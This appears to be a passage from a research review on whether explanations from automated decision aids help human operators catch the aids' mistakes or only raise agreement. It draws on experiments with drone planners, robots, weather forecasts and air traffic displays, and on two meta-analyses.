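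The online experiment came close to testing whether an explanation with no content persuades people. Two versions of the robot spoke during the mission, with remarks such as "I don't agree", while a third only showed its verdict in a text box. People changed their judgement after 68–69% of the talking robots' objections and 65% of the silent robot's. The remarks contained no evidence about the target, so they gave people no reason to change their judgement, and they added only three or four percentage points. They also did not clearly make the robot seem more intelligent. Any effect of the remarks was small compared with the effect of the robot's disagreement.

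Explaining how an aid works in general can also raise agreement. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. People followed its advice more often and performed better when instructions before the task described which features of the situation the aid used. The instructions could not show that any particular recommendation was right, so the increase in compliance fits the competence account. But the instructions may also have taught people which features to look at, and the improved performance suggests that they did more than make the aid seem competent.

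Telling people how well an algorithm performs does not always change how much they trust it. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 24 people as they watched a simulated algorithm identify letters. Half learned in advance which letter the algorithm handled better, but this made no detectable difference to their trust or to how their brains responded to its errors. The researchers suggest that people base their trust mainly on watching the algorithm perform. The experiment is a weak test of the competence account, though, because the message described a limitation, each group had only 12 people, and nobody had to act on the algorithm's answers.

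The account fits less well with results already described. If reasons only made an aid look competent, people would accept more of its advice, good and bad, without getting better at telling the two apart. But sensitivity rose in most of the Recommender experiments. In the first convoy experiment, a few words of reasoning cut wrong acceptances by almost two-thirds, and the people who saw the reasoning gave the lowest trust ratings. Explanations may raise agreement somewhat by making an aid look competent, but that can't be their only effect.

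### Whether checking seems worth the effort

The effort account draws on research into where people look. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, sets out a model of how operators divide their attention between parts of a display:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly something catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving attention to it. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks something is to happen there, and value is the importance of the task it serves. In this model, an operator is unlikely to compare an explanation with the map if the two are far apart, the aid has been right all morning and a mistake would do little harm.

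Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated NASA robot arm to show how expectancy can affect people. The guidance system was right on the first six trials, but on the seventh it had the wrong coordinates and directed the arm into a table. The more of the work the automation did, the better people performed while it was right and the worse they coped when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree falls harder, and attributes it partly to people looking less at the process that the automation controls. The experiment did not involve explanations, so this is another kind of over-trust that can occur without them.

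The vehicle-choice experiments support this account. Participants checked less when they had a fuller explanation and more when the stakes were high. Those with the high-transparency display missed a larger share of the aid's mistakes when it was usually right.

However, reliability does not always change an explanation's effect. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes four earlier experiments that varied both reliability and explanation, and only two found that the effect of one depended on the other. Short then ran two more experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, who were told to close a school if more than six inches of snow fell. An automated forecast was right either 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. The raw data tended to help more with the less reliable forecast, as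 the effort account would suggest, but Short describes this only as a trend.

Short also found that people relied on the more reliable forecast less than they should have, and cites earlier research in which people using a highly reliable aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. This pattern is hard to explain if people mainly wanted to save themselves trouble, because accepting the better forecast nearly every time would have been both easy and accurate.

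People also differ in how willing and able they are to check a system's advice. In *The benefits of automation transparency*, only participants with better attention control used the Recommender more accurately when it gave explanations. Those with poorer control may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, or they may have tried and failed. The difference matters a lot in practice because raising the stakes could help someone who is unwilling to check but not someone who can't follow the display.

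Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the machine's advice. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-trust in a meal-planning task. But Holbrook's own participants could take as long as they wanted to make a first judgement before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first seems to help little when people have no evidence to consider.

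### When reasons make an answer easy to check

According to the verification account, an explanation might help with good advice but not with bad because checking a specific concern is easier than finding an omission nobody has noticed. If the Recommender proposes a good plan and the operator is worried about a thunderstorm on the drone's route, the operator can resolve the doubt with one comparison, by finding the storm's symbol on the graph. But if the Recommender has left the storm out and the operator hasn't noticed it either, the operator would have to check every hazard on the map against the graph to find the mistake.

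The explanation therefore makes it much easier to confirm a good plan than to detect a bad one. That would raise the hit rate and leave the correct rejection rate almost unchanged, as happened with the Recommender. This account also fits the more favourable convoy result, since participants who remembered command's message needed only one comparison to see that it conflicted with the aid's reason.

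An experiment with air traffic displays provides more direct support. Wickens reports that 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks without a mistake, the aid recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. This conflict was hard to see on the ordinary radar screen, which showed the aircraft from above. Half the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes.

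The side view helped slightly when the aid was right and much more when the aid first failed. This is the opposite of the Recommender pattern, possibly because the Recommender's graph repeated the aid's omission, while the side view showed the other aircraft whether or not the aid had accounted for it.

The study was small, with 24 people in each group and one first failure per person, so a single person would change a group's success rate by about four percentage points. The side view showed evidence but not the aid's reasoning, so it counts as transparency in Wickens's broad sense but not as an explanation in the sense used here. It also supplied facts that the other group largely lacked, so it may have made checking possible, not just easier. Still, the result suggests that a display meant to expose mistakes should draw on something other than the calculation that produced them.

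Explanations may also be more useful when people learn whether past advice was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments for synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies where people learned the outcomes of their decisions, and with negative synergy in studies where they did not. The paper interprets this to mean that people need feedback to learn to verify the AI's reliability.

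The studies compared here may have differed in other ways, and the comparison does not show that people caught more mistakes. The Recommender's users received feedback after every mission, but the fuller explanation still did little to help them reject bad plans.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people analysing data with AI. They report that people who know a field well rely less on explanations of single recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. A doctor, for instance, may be able to choose a treatment from the patient's records. This gives some support to the idea that explanations help professional drone operators less than they help students.

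Experts may still be prone to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies disagreed on this even when the AI played a similar role, suggesting one option for the person to accept or reject. They argue that researchers often describe their tasks too poorly for anyone to work out why the results differ. They also note that overloaded users sometimes accept whatever the AI recommends and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why people react differently. The effort account explains the first reaction better than the second.

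### What the reviews and meta-analyses add

Sargent, Walter and Wickens published the largest meta-analysis of automation transparency in 2023, covering 81 studies. Short gives its main results as effect sizes, for which 0.2 usually counts as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. A negative figure for errors means fewer errors:

| Effect of transparency | Overall | Routine work | When automation failed |
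|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors less than half as much when the automation failed as it did in routine work, while dependence rose about four times as much. This worrying combination resembles the pattern in the vehicle experiments, but on a larger scale.

Greater dependence on failing automation should have led to more errors, yet errors fell. The two results probably come from different experiments, and "failure" here covers more than wrong recommendations that an operator can accept or reject. Even so, the fall in errors during failures is evidence that the competence cue is not the whole explanation, while the large rises in trust and dependence suggest that it plays some part.

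A second meta-analysis is less favourable to transparency. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 suitable experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and grouped them by how many types of information the display added. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that one group of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Overall, Rajabiyazdi found "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, so even these results could overstate the benefits of transparency.

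The two analyses chose and grouped studies differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other. If explanations mainly made the AI seem competent, they should have similar effects wherever people see them. If their value depends on how easily they let someone check an answer, results should vary widely with the task and the display, and an average over many tasks would be a poor predictor of the effect on a new one. Rajabiyazdi's results fit the second possibility better, although inconsistent methods could also produce such variation.

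The layout of a display can matter as much as its content. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed operators of nuclear plants. Operators responded faster to faults when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled, or when they received messages about what it was doing. But when separate screens showed the activities of software running the whole plant, operators verified less of the system's information and detected fewer deviations, despite working in a familiar field. The reason may be that following a separate screen takes effort and draws attention away from the instruments that would reveal a problem.

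The evidence suggests that explanations improve error detection unevenly mainly because some leave the advice harder to check than others. Effort then determines whether operators make the checks that a display allows. Explanations may also gain some of the extra agreement by making the system seem competent, but the clearest support for this comes from a robot that gave no reasons. No experiment has yet compared all three accounts by giving operators the same advice with either an empty reason, an ordinary explanation or one that exposes the mistake.

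Little of this research concerns drones. About six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed involved them, and people responded to proposals in only four of those. At least 12 of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the task. This report has no figure for drones alone from either of the broad meta-analyses. If the effort of checking the AI matters as much as it seems to, a drone display that makes mistakes easier to see could produce quite different results.
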